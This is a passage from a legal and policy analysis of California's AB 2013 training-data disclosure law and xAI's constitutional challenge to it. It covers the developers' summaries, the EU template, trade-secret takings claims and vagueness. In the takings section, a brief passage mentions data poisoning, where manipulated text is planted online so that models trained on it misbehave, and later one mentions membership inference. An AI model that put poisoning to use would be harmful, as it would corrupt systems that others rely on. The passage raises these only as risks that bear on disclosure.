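| Copyright and other rights | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Data "may include" other people's protected material | Some data is in the public domain; xAI has "the necessary rights" to the rest |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be present | May be present, if the sources contain it | May be present "incidentally" |
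| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Varies by model; refers readers to its model cards | From March 2023, continuing |
| First use | 2021 | No date | The month when training began, for each of eight models |

Google's summary is brief too. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single statement covers all of Google's generative products, from advertising and search to Pixel phones, YouTube and Gemini. OpenAI likewise wrote one summary for all its systems. Neither document helps a customer choose between two Google products or find out what changed in a new version of ChatGPT.

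AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include certain kinds of information, and the phrase "may include" in these summaries doesn't settle that. As Johnston points out, anyone could have written Anthropic's answer about consumer information without looking at the data. Google was a little more direct: "Some of the datasets also include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information." But "and/or" leaves unclear which kind they include, or whether they include both. On copyright, xAI gave an assurance about its legal position but did not state whether any of the data is under copyright, which a business would need to know to judge the risk for itself.

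OpenAI and xAI both wrote something close to a mission statement when explaining how their datasets serve their systems' purpose. OpenAI uses data to help its systems "better understand human language and the world", and xAI wants models that are "maximally truth-seeking". Neither company links any kind of data to a particular ability. xAI fears that having to address this topic could force it to reveal its opinions about datasets, but so far the developers have addressed it without revealing any.

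Some answers are more useful. xAI, the plaintiff, gave the most precise dates, reporting that it began training Grok 1 in about August 2023 and Grok 4.1 in about May 2025. It also reported using data from users for every model after the first. OpenAI tells users that they can keep their content out of training and ask it to remove some personal information from ChatGPT's responses. That may be the most practical information in any of the summaries for an ordinary user, but none of the twelve topics requires it.

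Shen and colleagues and Johnston both consider Anthropic's summary the most detailed of those they compared, but Johnston doubts that it is accurate. The summary gives the size of the training data as "billions", which is probably too low by a factor of thousands, since Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic refers readers to its model cards for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. The summary also leaves out the books that Anthropic bought and scanned, and the pirated books that came to light in a lawsuit. If Anthropic used those books to train any model released since 2022, it omitted a source that many authors and some customers would care about. Johnston suspects that Anthropic had its own chatbot write the summary, which would be harmless if somebody then checked the text against the data. A program that detects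 AI-generated text also classified the summary as AI-generated.

Much of what the summaries contain was already public. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists the web, commercial datasets, users and paid workers, and the chats and coding sessions that customers allow it to use. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University project that compares what developers disclose, went further and asked companies which of six listed methods they used to acquire data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic uses five of them: crawling the web, collecting data from its own products, licensing, human annotation and generating synthetic data. The index appeared in December 2025, before AB 2013 took effect, and participation was voluntary.

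This weakens the case for applying the law to Anthropic, because a required summary adds little to a fuller voluntary answer. The objection is weaker for developers that volunteer less, and a company can stop volunteering information at any time.

### Which goals a summary can serve

Shen and colleagues at Stanford argue that laws like AB 2013 rest on three mistaken assumptions. Three of the researchers had helped create the transparency index, so they are not opponents of disclosure. They analyzed laws and earlier research but did not test any consumers.

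The first mistake, which the paper calls the specification gap, is to assume that the required information serves the stated goal. The paper works out the least a developer would have to disclose to meet each of several goals. The table compares some of these minimums with what AB 2013 requires.

| Goal | Least information needed | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that does not use personal data | A statement of whether the data includes any | Yes |
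| Judge whether a model's predictions suit one's own circumstances | The sources of the data and how the developer collected it | Partly, in a high-level summary |
| Find out whether a developer used one's own name, photograph or book | A tool that gives a yes or no for a particular item | No |
| Check whether the data represents a population | A large sample, or all the data | No |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | A tool that gives a yes or no for a particular item | No |

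The first two goals are closest to California's argument about shopping, and a summary could be enough for those if developers answered properly. The other three matter more to authors and researchers, and no high-level summary can achieve them. The paper partly supports xAI on bias. A developer can correct for unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight, and can also produce a biased model from representative data, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

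The second mistake Shen and colleagues identify, which they call the enforcement gap, is assuming that companies will comply and tell the truth. California's unfair competition law, the likely route for enforcing AB 2013, allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover under the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act. A candid answer about copyright or privacy could also help someone sue the developer for far more than the penalty. This could explain the answers that contain "may". Popular AI notes, however, that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement.

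Food labels, the favourite comparison of California's supporters, had a similar problem. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 per cent of products were mislabelled for vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this sampling.

The third mistake, the impact gap, is to assume that accurate information will change what people do. Shen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Readers may not understand the documents, as with US home loans, where borrowers face some 50 disclosure forms. Buyers may have no real alternative if every good model was trained on much the same web pages. And developers may change the document but not their practices. After the United States required labels to disclose sesame, more foods listed it, because producers were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little.

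The paper recommends writing the summaries for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain the details to everyone else. That would make the summaries more valuable, but California's argument would then depend on benefits that reach consumers only if someone interprets the summaries for them.

### Europe's more detailed form

The EU has tried to solve part of this problem with a standard form. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. AB 2013 has no template, so developers can choose their own format. For example, QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data* is a series of questions and answers, while OpenAI wrote a few paragraphs.

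The European form has separate boxes for public datasets, licensed data, other private data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Developers must select a size range for each medium, name large public datasets and describe the websites they crawled. They must also explain how they respected requests not to use material and how they removed illegal content. AB 2013 covers more in some respects, because the European form has no separate questions about personal information, the purpose of the datasets or when the developer first used them. The European form is mainly for copyright holders and others who want to enforce their rights, whereas California puts the emphasis on people choosing a product.

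Blankvoort and colleagues developed a method for grading these European summaries. They reviewed 54 studies of documentation quality, selected seven, and chose six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness measure transparency, while accessibility and comprehension measure usefulness. They turned these criteria into 242 questions, of which 46 dealt with data from crawling and only 14 with user data. By 12 January 2026, an exhaustive search had found only five summaries, and the major developers had not yet published any. Five summaries are too few to support broad conclusions about the industry, and even a good grade would not show that a summary influenced anyone's purchase, because the method grades only how well the document is made.

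The major developers have since published European summaries too, and for two of them these can be compared with the Californian ones. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Its Californian summary, which covers models up to Grok 4.1, does not mention images, audio or video. In Europe xAI also disclosed that it had licensed text and images, but no audio or video, from rights holders, and that it trained on social media posts and conversations with Grok.

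OpenAI's European disclosure, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), names one dataset, Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The summary gives the period for crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026, but in California OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the earlier date probably reflects archives that others had compiled. Both answers may be defensible, but a Californian who wanted to know how old the material was would have been misled by about five years.

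Companies can fill in a form without giving specific answers. Neither xAI nor OpenAI named a single website under the heading for the most relevant domain names. Both instead listed general categories: research repositories, patents, legal and government resources, document sharing, community sites and "region-specific portals". Their descriptions of private data give consumers no basis for choosing between Grok and ChatGPT. Both used nearly the same sentence about data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", and xAI added only that the data consisted of text, images, audio or video.

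Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared eleven European summaries from nine developers in July 2026. The size ranges were of little use. Six models, including both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with three billion parameters, fell in the highest range for text, which has no upper limit. The other five fell in the range from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

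The developers differed more in the kinds of source they used. Meta, OpenAI and xAI had used all six kinds, but the Swiss model Apertus relied only on public datasets, and Bria had trained an image generator entirely on images it had licensed. A company that worries about copyright claims could reasonably prefer Bria. This is the best evidence in the European documents for California's view, and it also shows that Shen and colleagues were a little too pessimistic about alternatives, at least for images. AB 2013 also covers licensing, as one of its twelve topics. Customers choosing between the best-known chatbots gain much less, because the developers of those chatbots give nearly the same answers.

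### What professional buyers do with such documents

People who buy AI for an organisation have more reason than most to read about how a developer made it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a questionnaire from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. Companies that want to sell AI to member governments voluntarily answer its 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, data, testing and intended use. The researchers conducted about 20 hours of interviews with nine people from such companies and ten from public agencies, and examined 39 completed questionnaires.

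Officials hoped to use the answers to assess risks and check suppliers, while companies often treated the questionnaire as marketing or as a formality. Companies were cautious because they feared lawsuits and competitors, and their answers often lacked the detail that officials needed. The coalition mainly checked that the forms were complete and left each government to judge the content.

The questionnaires were still of some use, because they gave officials a place to start and a reason to ask more. That supports California's argument for large customers, who can insist on a meeting before they sign a contract, but an individual who pays for Grok each month can't do that. The study also looked at voluntary answers from a modest number of companies, so a compulsory and properly enforced summary might do better. AB 2013 is compulsory, but the summaries posted so far have much the same weakness.

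### The dilemma of detail

California answers the trade secrets claim by stressing how little a high-level summary has to contain. But the less a summary contains, the harder it is to believe that it helps anyone choose. Better drafting by developers would only partly solve this problem, and requiring more detail would strengthen xAI's argument about secrecy as well as California's argument about consumers.

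xAI's position is more consistent than it may seem. It says the same details are useless to customers and valuable to rivals, and both can be true, since a rival employs engineers who know what to do with them. But xAI cannot easily rely on the thinness of its own summary. If that document complies with the law, the law costs xAI very little. If the law requires more, then the summaries that customers have seen so far are a poor guide to what it could achieve.

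Some details are probably worth more to a customer than to a rival, so the dilemma is probably not complete. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that has licensed a newspaper archive to show what customers and rivals might each gain as the description becomes more precise.

| What the developer publishes | Value to a customer | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| "Data from third parties" | Almost none | Almost none |
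| "A licensed archive of news articles, collected up to June 2026" | Shows that the developer had permission, and how recent the news is | Small |
| The name of the newspaper group | Helps a reader judge quality and political slant | Shows whom to approach for a similar deal |
| The archive's share of the training data, and the rules for filtering it | Little more for most people | Considerable |

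The second version is much more informative than what OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has published, and it gives away little. The Institute for Law & AI argues similarly that a developer with an efficient new method of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the method. The conflict is over the third version, where a dataset's name is useful to both readers. Even there the balance varies, because some datasets are so well known that a rival gains nothing from learning that a developer used them, as with Common Crawl.

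California would therefore do best to ask for plain answers where developers now write "may", and for descriptions at about the second level. That would give customers information they do not have today. It would not be enough for authors to find their own books or for researchers to check for bias, so California would have to stop counting those benefits in the law's favour.

### Evidence that could settle it

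None of these studies tested whether people choose differently after reading an AB 2013 summary. The closest is a 2026 study by Erlei and colleagues, cited by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, of what happens in a market when buyers know less than sellers about AI systems. But that study concerned the systems' *capabilities*, so xAI could just as well cite it in favour of model cards.

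An experiment could test whether the summaries help consumers. Researchers could ask people to choose a chatbot for a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions or writing a company's advertisements. One group would see the real summaries, another would see fuller summaries with named sources, a third would see model cards, and a fourth would see both the model cards and the real summaries. If the fourth group chose no differently from the third, xAI would be right that the summaries, as developers now write them, add nothing. If only the fuller summaries changed people's choices, disclosure would benefit consumers as California argues, but only with the level of detail that xAI most wants to avoid.

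The researchers would also need to check that people made better choices, not just different ones. For example, someone who cares about privacy should end up with a product that does not train on conversations, rather than the one with the most reassuring summary. It would make sense to test purchasing staff separately from the general public, because a law can help one group and not the other.

Evidence from company records would cost less to gather. xAI has large business customers, and its files would show whether they ask about training data before they sign. If they often do, xAI will have difficulty maintaining that only its rivals are interested. If they ask about test results and prices but never about data, California's case becomes weaker. It would also help to know how many people open the summaries and where they work. The parties could obtain such records from each other in discovery,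 but Judge Bernal has paused his court's proceedings during the appeal, according to Popular AI.

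## The third disagreement: whether disclosure takes trade secrets without payment

xAI's property claim is that AB 2013 forces it to publish trade secrets, and so takes them without the payment that the Fifth Amendment requires. Judge Bernal thought xAI would probably fail at the first step, because it had not shown that it had any particular secret for the law to expose. The later steps still matter, since xAI can come back with better evidence.

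### How information becomes property

Trade secrets are not registered. Under California's trade secrets statute and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies, roughly, if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The federal statute also excludes information that others could readily discover by proper means, a condition missing from California's definition. A novel combination of public facts can also qualify.

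The owner of a trade secret can sue a rival who bribes an employee for it, but not one who works it out independently. Once the information is public, the owner has nothing left to protect, so a duty to publish it destroys the trade secret. A patent owner loses very little from such a duty, because an inventor already publishes the invention in return for an exclusive right to it for a period of years.

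AI developers depend on secrecy more than most companies do. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, which excludes model weights, and that patents do not cover abstract ideas such as a description of a new algorithm. Much of the progress in AI comes from technical know-how and better data selection, which only trade secret law protects.

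The Supreme Court has decided only one case on an alleged taking of trade secrets, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), and it held that the Fifth Amendment protects them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides. The agency could use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and could disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that Monsanto could have a claim for data it submitted from 1972 to 1978, when federal law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, if the agency violated that guarantee. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted earlier, without such a guarantee, or later, when it knew what the agency could do with the data.

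### What xAI says it is protecting

xAI claims three things as trade secrets: the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its cleaning methods. In its motion, it argued that a competitor that knew the sources could acquire the ones it lacked. The competitor could also learn from the sizes where its own collection fell short, and from the cleaning methods which data xAI believes improves a model most. xAI also considers the balance between public and private sources, and between text, images and audio, to be valuable.

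xAI has a good case that it guards this information. All employees sign confidentiality provisions. The company stores its datasets in locations known only to the staff who need them, limits access by role, and ends access when a project no longer requires it. It also runs security alerts, simulates breaches and encourages staff to report unauthorised access. California courts have accepted similar precautions as reasonable.

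xAI has a harder time showing that a summary would give away anything valuable. It points to lawsuits against OpenAI and Stability AI in which courts limited who could see the companies' training data. Those orders show that judges take the sensitivity of training data seriously, but the orders concern the data itself, which AB 2013 does not require anyone to hand over. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that companies find it easier to claim trade secrets in specific instructions, such as a recipe, than in general descriptions. For example, how a developer divides its data between pre-training and later stages might well be a secret, but AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose it.

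xAI's claim is also weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without going to court. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that if the attorney general accepts summaries like theirs, xAI will have to show why its own would reveal more. xAI can no longer claim secrecy for anything it has published, including the size ranges and types of data for Grok 4.5 that it disclosed in Europe. It can still claim secrecy for the exact figures and the names behind the general categories.

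### Taking the right to exclude

xAI's more ambitious theory is that AB 2013 is a taking per se, which would spare the court from weighing xAI's losses against the state's reasons. It relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), about a California rule that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The farmers kept their land and the visits were short, but the Supreme Court still held that the rule was a per se taking because it appropriated their right to exclude people.

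xAI argues that a trade secret is little more than the right to exclude others. Publishing the secret would therefore destroy it, unlike a rule requiring a farmer to admit union organisers, which leaves the farmer with a farm. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court called the right to exclude others "central to the very definition of the property interest".

One objection is that California would acquire nothing, since publication destroys a trade secret instead of transferring it to the state. xAI has an answer in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A shipbuilder had not paid its suppliers, who therefore had liens, or legal claims, on its unfinished boats. The federal government took over the boats and made the liens unenforceable, and the Supreme Court held that it had to compensate the suppliers for the lost value of their liens.

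The larger obstacle is the Ninth Circuit's decision in the Oregon drug-pricing case, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The takings claim concerned a clause that lets Oregon publish a drug manufacturer's trade secrets if the public interest requires it. Manufacturers had marked thousands of items as trade secrets, and the state had never published any. Relying on a rule from a case about beachfront land, they argued that every such publication would be a per se taking because it would leave them with no economically beneficial use of the secret.

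The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument for three reasons. First, the Supreme Court had used a more flexible test in *Monsanto*. Second, the Supreme Court had suggested in the beachfront case that owners of personal property should expect more regulation than owners of land. Third, some disclosures might leave a secret with part of its value.

The drug companies had not claimed that Oregon's law was like a physical invasion, so xAI can say that the Ninth Circuit has yet to consider its *Cedar Point* argument. But the court's point about *Monsanto* applies to that argument too. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI replied that the justices analysed every takings claim with the flexible test in 1984, when they decided *Monsanto*, and that in practice they let a single factor decide that case. That may persuade the Supreme Court, but a Ninth Circuit panel would find it hard to reconcile with *Stolfi*.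 Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a per se claim over trade secrets, and adds that xAI would have to show that a summary reveals a secret, not just that it hints at one.

### Cigarette ingredients and drug prices

The flexible test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark, build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court found no taking after considering whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investments, how much economic harm it did, and the character of the government's action. For the last factor, which is the vaguest, a court asks whether the government has done something like seizing property or has only adjusted the rules of economic life for the common good.

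xAI's best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), from the federal appeals court in Boston. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the added ingredients in each brand in order of amount, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health. The court struck the requirement down by two votes to one. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority did not agree on the reason. One found a per se taking, while the other applied the *Penn Central* factors and wrote that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets.

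In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit applied the same factors and ruled for Oregon on all three. It reasoned that drug companies work in a heavily regulated market and should expect disclosure rules. Oregon had never promised them secrecy, and since 1987 its trade secrets law had made an exception for disclosures that the public interest requires. The property-law blog Inverse Condemnation called this a "bootstrap rationale", because a state could defend each new regulation by pointing to the regulations it already has.

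The two laws also threatened different kinds of secret. A list of a cigarette's ingredients by amount is close to a recipe, so publishing it would have helped anyone copy the cigarette. The drug companies had asked the Ninth Circuit to rule against every disclosure Oregon might make, including some that might do little harm. xAI has avoided that problem by challenging AB 2013 only as it applies to itself, but it must then prove its own losses.

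### The three factors applied to xAI

On expectations, xAI says that it started building models in March and April 2023, while AB 2013 reached the legislature only in January 2024. In its first months, xAI could not have known that California would ask about its datasets. This argument is strong for Grok-1, which came out in November 2023. It is weaker for Grok-2, which came out in August 2024, the month legislators passed the bill, and very weak for data that xAI first collected for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which both came out after the governor signed it. However, the trade secrets are in the datasets and methods, not the models, so if xAI found an unusual source in 2023 and used it again for Grok-4, it can still say that it invested in finding that source before anyone proposed the law.

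California answered in February that xAI should have expected "increased regulatory scrutiny" even in so new a field, a passage xAI later quoted to the Supreme Court. Hattingh agrees, noting that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and that nobody had an established right to keep a high-level summary of training data secret. But *Stolfi* concerned an industry that had been regulated in detail for decades, while generative AI had almost no regulation in 2023. If companies lose these claims merely because they should have expected some regulation of a new technology, very few could win.

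xAI overstates its own precedent too. It told the Supreme Court that the pesticide makers in *Monsanto* had valid expectations of secrecy despite decades of regulation. It did not mention that the justices recognised those expectations only for the years in which a statute promised confidentiality. xAI never had such a promise, only the general law against stealing trade secrets. On the other hand, Monsanto had chosen to give its data to the government in order to get a licence, and xAI has given California nothing.

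The state can also argue that xAI is free to stay out of California. The Supreme Court told Monsanto that it could sell its pesticides abroad if it valued its secrets more than American sales, and the Ninth Circuit made a similar point to the drug companies about Oregon. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop, the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit that a government can grant in exchange for property. It contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides, and a court would have to decide whether a chatbot is more like the raisins or the pesticides. As Hattingh points out, leaving California now would not help xAI with the models it has already released there.

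The size of the economic effect depends partly on what counts as the property. Publishing a list of sources destroys all of the property if it is the list's secrecy, but if it is the datasets themselves, xAI keeps most of their value because it can still train models with them. xAI says the advantage over rivals is what matters, and *Monsanto* supports that. The Ninth Circuit expected the economic harm to vary with the secret and with how much of it became public, so a general statement that datasets are valuable will not be enough.

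xAI has a better argument than the drug companies had about the character of the government's action. Oregon can publish a trade secret only after an official decides that the public interest requires disclosure. AB 2013 provides for no such decision, and developers cannot mark anything as confidential. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to a regulator might have met some of the public's needs while preserving secrecy.

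The public interest behind California's law is real, but disclosure may also work against it. Hattingh notes, for example, that knowing the sources of training data would help outsiders judge the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants manipulated text online so that models trained on it misbehave. Musser warns that even general information about how a developer collects data can help an attacker do this.

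The Supreme Court may change the law on reasonable expectations. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, the drug companies also ask in their petition whether businesses in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. The Oregon Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) presents a narrower question, whether a law that permits disclosure in the public interest is invalid on its face. A win for the drug companies would deprive California of one argument against xAI, but xAI would still have to identify a secret.

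### The Justia example

xAI's motion contains one concrete illustration of how a source can be a secret. Many developers, it says, train their models on legal texts from obvious places such as the websites of state and federal courts. Others may also use less obvious ones, such as the Government Publishing Office or Justia, a free website that publishes court decisions and other legal material. A developer that used Justia might have data its rivals lacked, and its model might answer legal questions better.

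If xAI had done this, it could have described the dataset as "public court records" or named Justia. The table shows what a rival would learn from each description.

| What a rival wants to know | "Public court records" | "Court records from Justia" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model train on legal texts? | Yes, as most people would guess | Yes |
| Where can we get the same texts? | Only the obvious places | One particular website |
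| Did the developer think this site worth using? | Not disclosed | Yes |
| How much text did it take from there? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| How did it clean the text, and how much weight did it give it? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The first description gives a rival practically nothing. The second saves it some searching and may show that Justia's material is worth processing. But anyone who looks for court decisions online is likely to come across Justia, so its name is a poor example of something competitors don't know. Rivals may also be able to identify a source without xAI's help. Musser describes "membership inference", in which an outsider tests a model with carefully chosen inputs to see whether its training data included a particular text. Where that works, rivals can discover the source by proper means, which counts against secrecy under the federal statute.

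A long list of sources could be valuable even if no single name on it were secret. If xAI had to name Justia along with thousands of other websites, a rival could compare the list with its own and fill the gaps. But AB 2013 calls for a high-level summary, so xAI would have to show that California is likely to demand something close to a complete list.

The motion's other legal example is stronger. A developer might assemble briefs on common legal questions from sources that are not public. If it disclosed "a private collection of legal briefs", a rival would learn that such collections are useful. If it also named the law firm that supplied them, the rival could approach that firm. The name might well be a trade secret, particularly if the firm were free to supply other developers. According to the law firm Goodwin, xAI's complaint claimed secrecy for any source more specific than "the Internet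 writ large". That claim covers the supplying firm's name, but it also covers "public court records", which is much harder to defend.

### Why xAI lost on this claim

Judge Bernal acknowledged the importance of datasets in AI and wrote that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But he could not rule in xAI's favour at this stage because it had pleaded its claim in a "generalized, abstract" way.

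The Ninth Circuit requires the owner of a trade secret to describe it in enough detail to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. As PPC Land reports, xAI had not alleged that any of its datasets was unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". A company can still have a trade secret in the small part of its data that nobody else has, but xAI had to allege that it had such data. The Justia example did not help, because the motion says only that "some" developers may use the site, not that xAI does.

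Nathan and colleagues quote the judge as ruling on "the Complaint as pled". That is a slightly odd basis for denying an injunction, because a court can also consider evidence outside the complaint, and xAI had filed two declarations with its motion. But as the motion describes them, the declarations explain how developers use data and how xAI protects its own, without identifying a secret source or method.

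xAI faces a genuine difficulty here. If it names a secret source in a public court filing in order to show that AB 2013 would expose it, it has exposed the source itself. Courts have a standard solution, which is to let a company file the sensitive details under seal so that only the judge and the other side's lawyers can read them. The court orders xAI cites as proof that training data is valuable also show that judges know how to protect it. xAI has experience of such disputes too, having sued a former engineer over trade secrets in August 2025.

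Filing under seal carries some risk, since more people learn the secret and could leak it. The public also generally has a right to see court records, although courts can make exceptions to protect trade secrets. But xAI could have supplied much of what Judge Bernal found missing without a seal. For instance, it could have stated publicly that it licenses a collection no competitor has, and named the supplier only in a sealed filing. JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* advises other companies to document precisely which data and methods they consider trade secrets and why.

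### Payment or an injunction

Even if xAI proved a taking, it might not be entitled to an injunction. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", so the usual remedy is money. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said that a court cannot block a taking for public use if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, and it repeated the principle in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). The loss of a secret is permanent, as xAI says, but money is also the remedy for other permanent losses, such as when the government demolishes a house to build a road.

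xAI replies that AB 2013 provides no way to claim compensation. It cites *PhRMA v. Williams* (2023), in which a federal appeals court let drug companies seek an injunction against a Minnesota law that made them supply free insulin. The companies could have sued for compensation in state court, but they would have had to do so again and again as they handed over more insulin. xAI could say something similar, because it must post new documentation whenever it releases or substantially modifies a model. The comparison is imperfect, since a company can supply insulin many times but can lose a particular secret only once.

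Although AB 2013 has no provision for payment, California's constitution requires compensation when the state takes or damages private property for public use, and owners can sue for it in state court. xAI would be asking a court to apply that rule to trade secrets, an unusual kind of property, and the result is uncertain.

xAI could also seek a declaration that publication would be a taking, without asking the court to suspend the law. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Stolfi* that such a declaration would bind Oregon in later lawsuits over compensation. xAI's complaint asks for both a declaration and an injunction, so the court could issue a declaration alone if the company eventually identifies a secret.

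xAI has another route to an injunction. A government may not take property for private use even if it pays, and xAI argues that AB 2013 has no public purpose because it mainly benefits competitors. The justices rejected a similar argument in *Monsanto*. Competitors benefited most directly from the agency's use of Monsanto's data, but Congress could reasonably believe that the public would gain from less duplicated research and quicker access to new products. California has a more direct public benefit to point to, since it wants customers themselves to read the summaries.

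Legislators could make an injunction less likely by providing for payment. Musser notes that the pesticide statute in *Monsanto* sent some disputes over the value of data to arbitration, and recommends similar procedures for AI laws. An arbitrator would then have to price each disclosure. Prices could range from a large sum for the name of an exclusive supplier to less than the cost of the hearing for the name of a free website such as Justia.

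## Whether developers can tell what the law requires

The trade secrets dispute depends on how much detail a summary must contain. xAI argues that nobody can tell, and that AB 2013 is therefore unconstitutionally vague. Judge Bernal thought this claim would probably fail too, but he answered some of xAI's complaints about the wording better than others and postponed deciding one.

### What makes a law too vague

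A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires or if officials can enforce it as they please. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against television networks for brief swearing and nudity because the regulator had tightened its policy only after the broadcasts.

Courts apply the test more strictly when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what the law prohibits will avoid saying things that are legal. xAI cited a 1963 Supreme Court decision that requires such laws to have "narrow specificity". The company argued that uncertainty about AB 2013 could make developers disclose more than they have to, or drop datasets they fear California would consider biased.

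It is less clear how strict the test should be for AB 2013. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a town that licensed shops selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said that economic regulation can be less precise because businesses can study the rules and ask officials what they mean. It also tolerated more uncertainty where the penalties are civil. If the summaries are commercial speech, California can argue that AB 2013 is closer to economic regulation than to a restriction on political debate.

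### What xAI says it cannot tell

AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". According to PPC Land, xAI asked in its complaint whether it could list "the Internet" as a source or had to name "state and federal court websites" or the Library of Congress. In its motion, xAI raised the possibility that every collection taken from a large website could be a separate dataset, and every byte a data point.

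In the passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Bernal replied that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards. The motion supports him, because in it xAI defines datasets as collections of stored information used to develop and train generative systems, and gives a spreadsheet of addresses and emails as an example of a table of data points.

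A developer can understand the word "dataset" and still not know how many datasets it has used. A copy of the public web might be one dataset or millions, depending on whether each site counts separately. California's best answer is that legislators dropped an early requirement to describe each dataset, so a developer can comply without an exact count. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all gave their data point figures in tokens, which suggests that developers can find a workable unit without a definition.

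xAI's best-known complaint is that a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages. The judge conceded that the phrase was not "the picture of clarity standing alone", but pointed out that "a precise list of information" follows it. The list tells developers which topics to cover and says much less about how deeply to cover them. Even so, xAI's choice between 100 words and 100 pages exaggerates the problem. "High-level" ordinarily means without much detail, and a short document that addresses all twelve topics truthfully would fit that description.

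The list of topics is also open-ended, since the summary must include but is "not limited to" those topics. xAI said it could not know what else to provide. Judge Bernal relied on Ninth Circuit case law that criteria can be clear enough without a list of factors, and reasoned that an incomplete list should therefore be enough.

That comparison is not quite right, because factors help someone make a decision, while the twelve topics are things a developer must publish. Nobody breaks the law because a list of factors is incomplete, but a developer could in theory break it by leaving out an unlisted thirteenth topic. A court could avoid this problem by reading the phrase as permission to add information, or by limiting any further duty to closely similar facts. xAI's objection to the wording is fair, but it would be stronger if California had ever demanded something outside the list.

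The hardest of xAI's questions is which datasets the summary must cover. The statute requires developers to post documentation about the data used to "train" a system, but the summary must cover datasets used in its "development". xAI says developers use far more datasets in development than in training. Suppose engineers buy a collection of medical articles, study it while planning a model, and then decide not to train on it. They have arguably used it in development, so a developer could reasonably wonder whether to mention it.

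Judge Bernal did not decide whether developers can tell what the law requires, saying he needed more evidence about what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the terms. His caution here is easier to justify than his similar caution about the state's interest under the Central Hudson test, because xAI has the burden of proving vagueness. California also has a good textual argument. The summary is part of the documentation about training data, so it would be odd for it to cover data the developer never used for training. A law that needs interpretation is not necessarily vague, and courts regularly settle ambiguities like this one.

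Finally, xAI asked whether a company must publish summaries for systems that it licenses from another developer, or that it builds into its own product and improves. For example, a bank that offers customers a chatbot based on someone else's model may not know what data the model was trained on. The law covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, but the bank could be unsure whether its changes are substantial, and whether it must describe the original training data or only the data it added. The judge declined to decide because xAI had not alleged that it had any such system.

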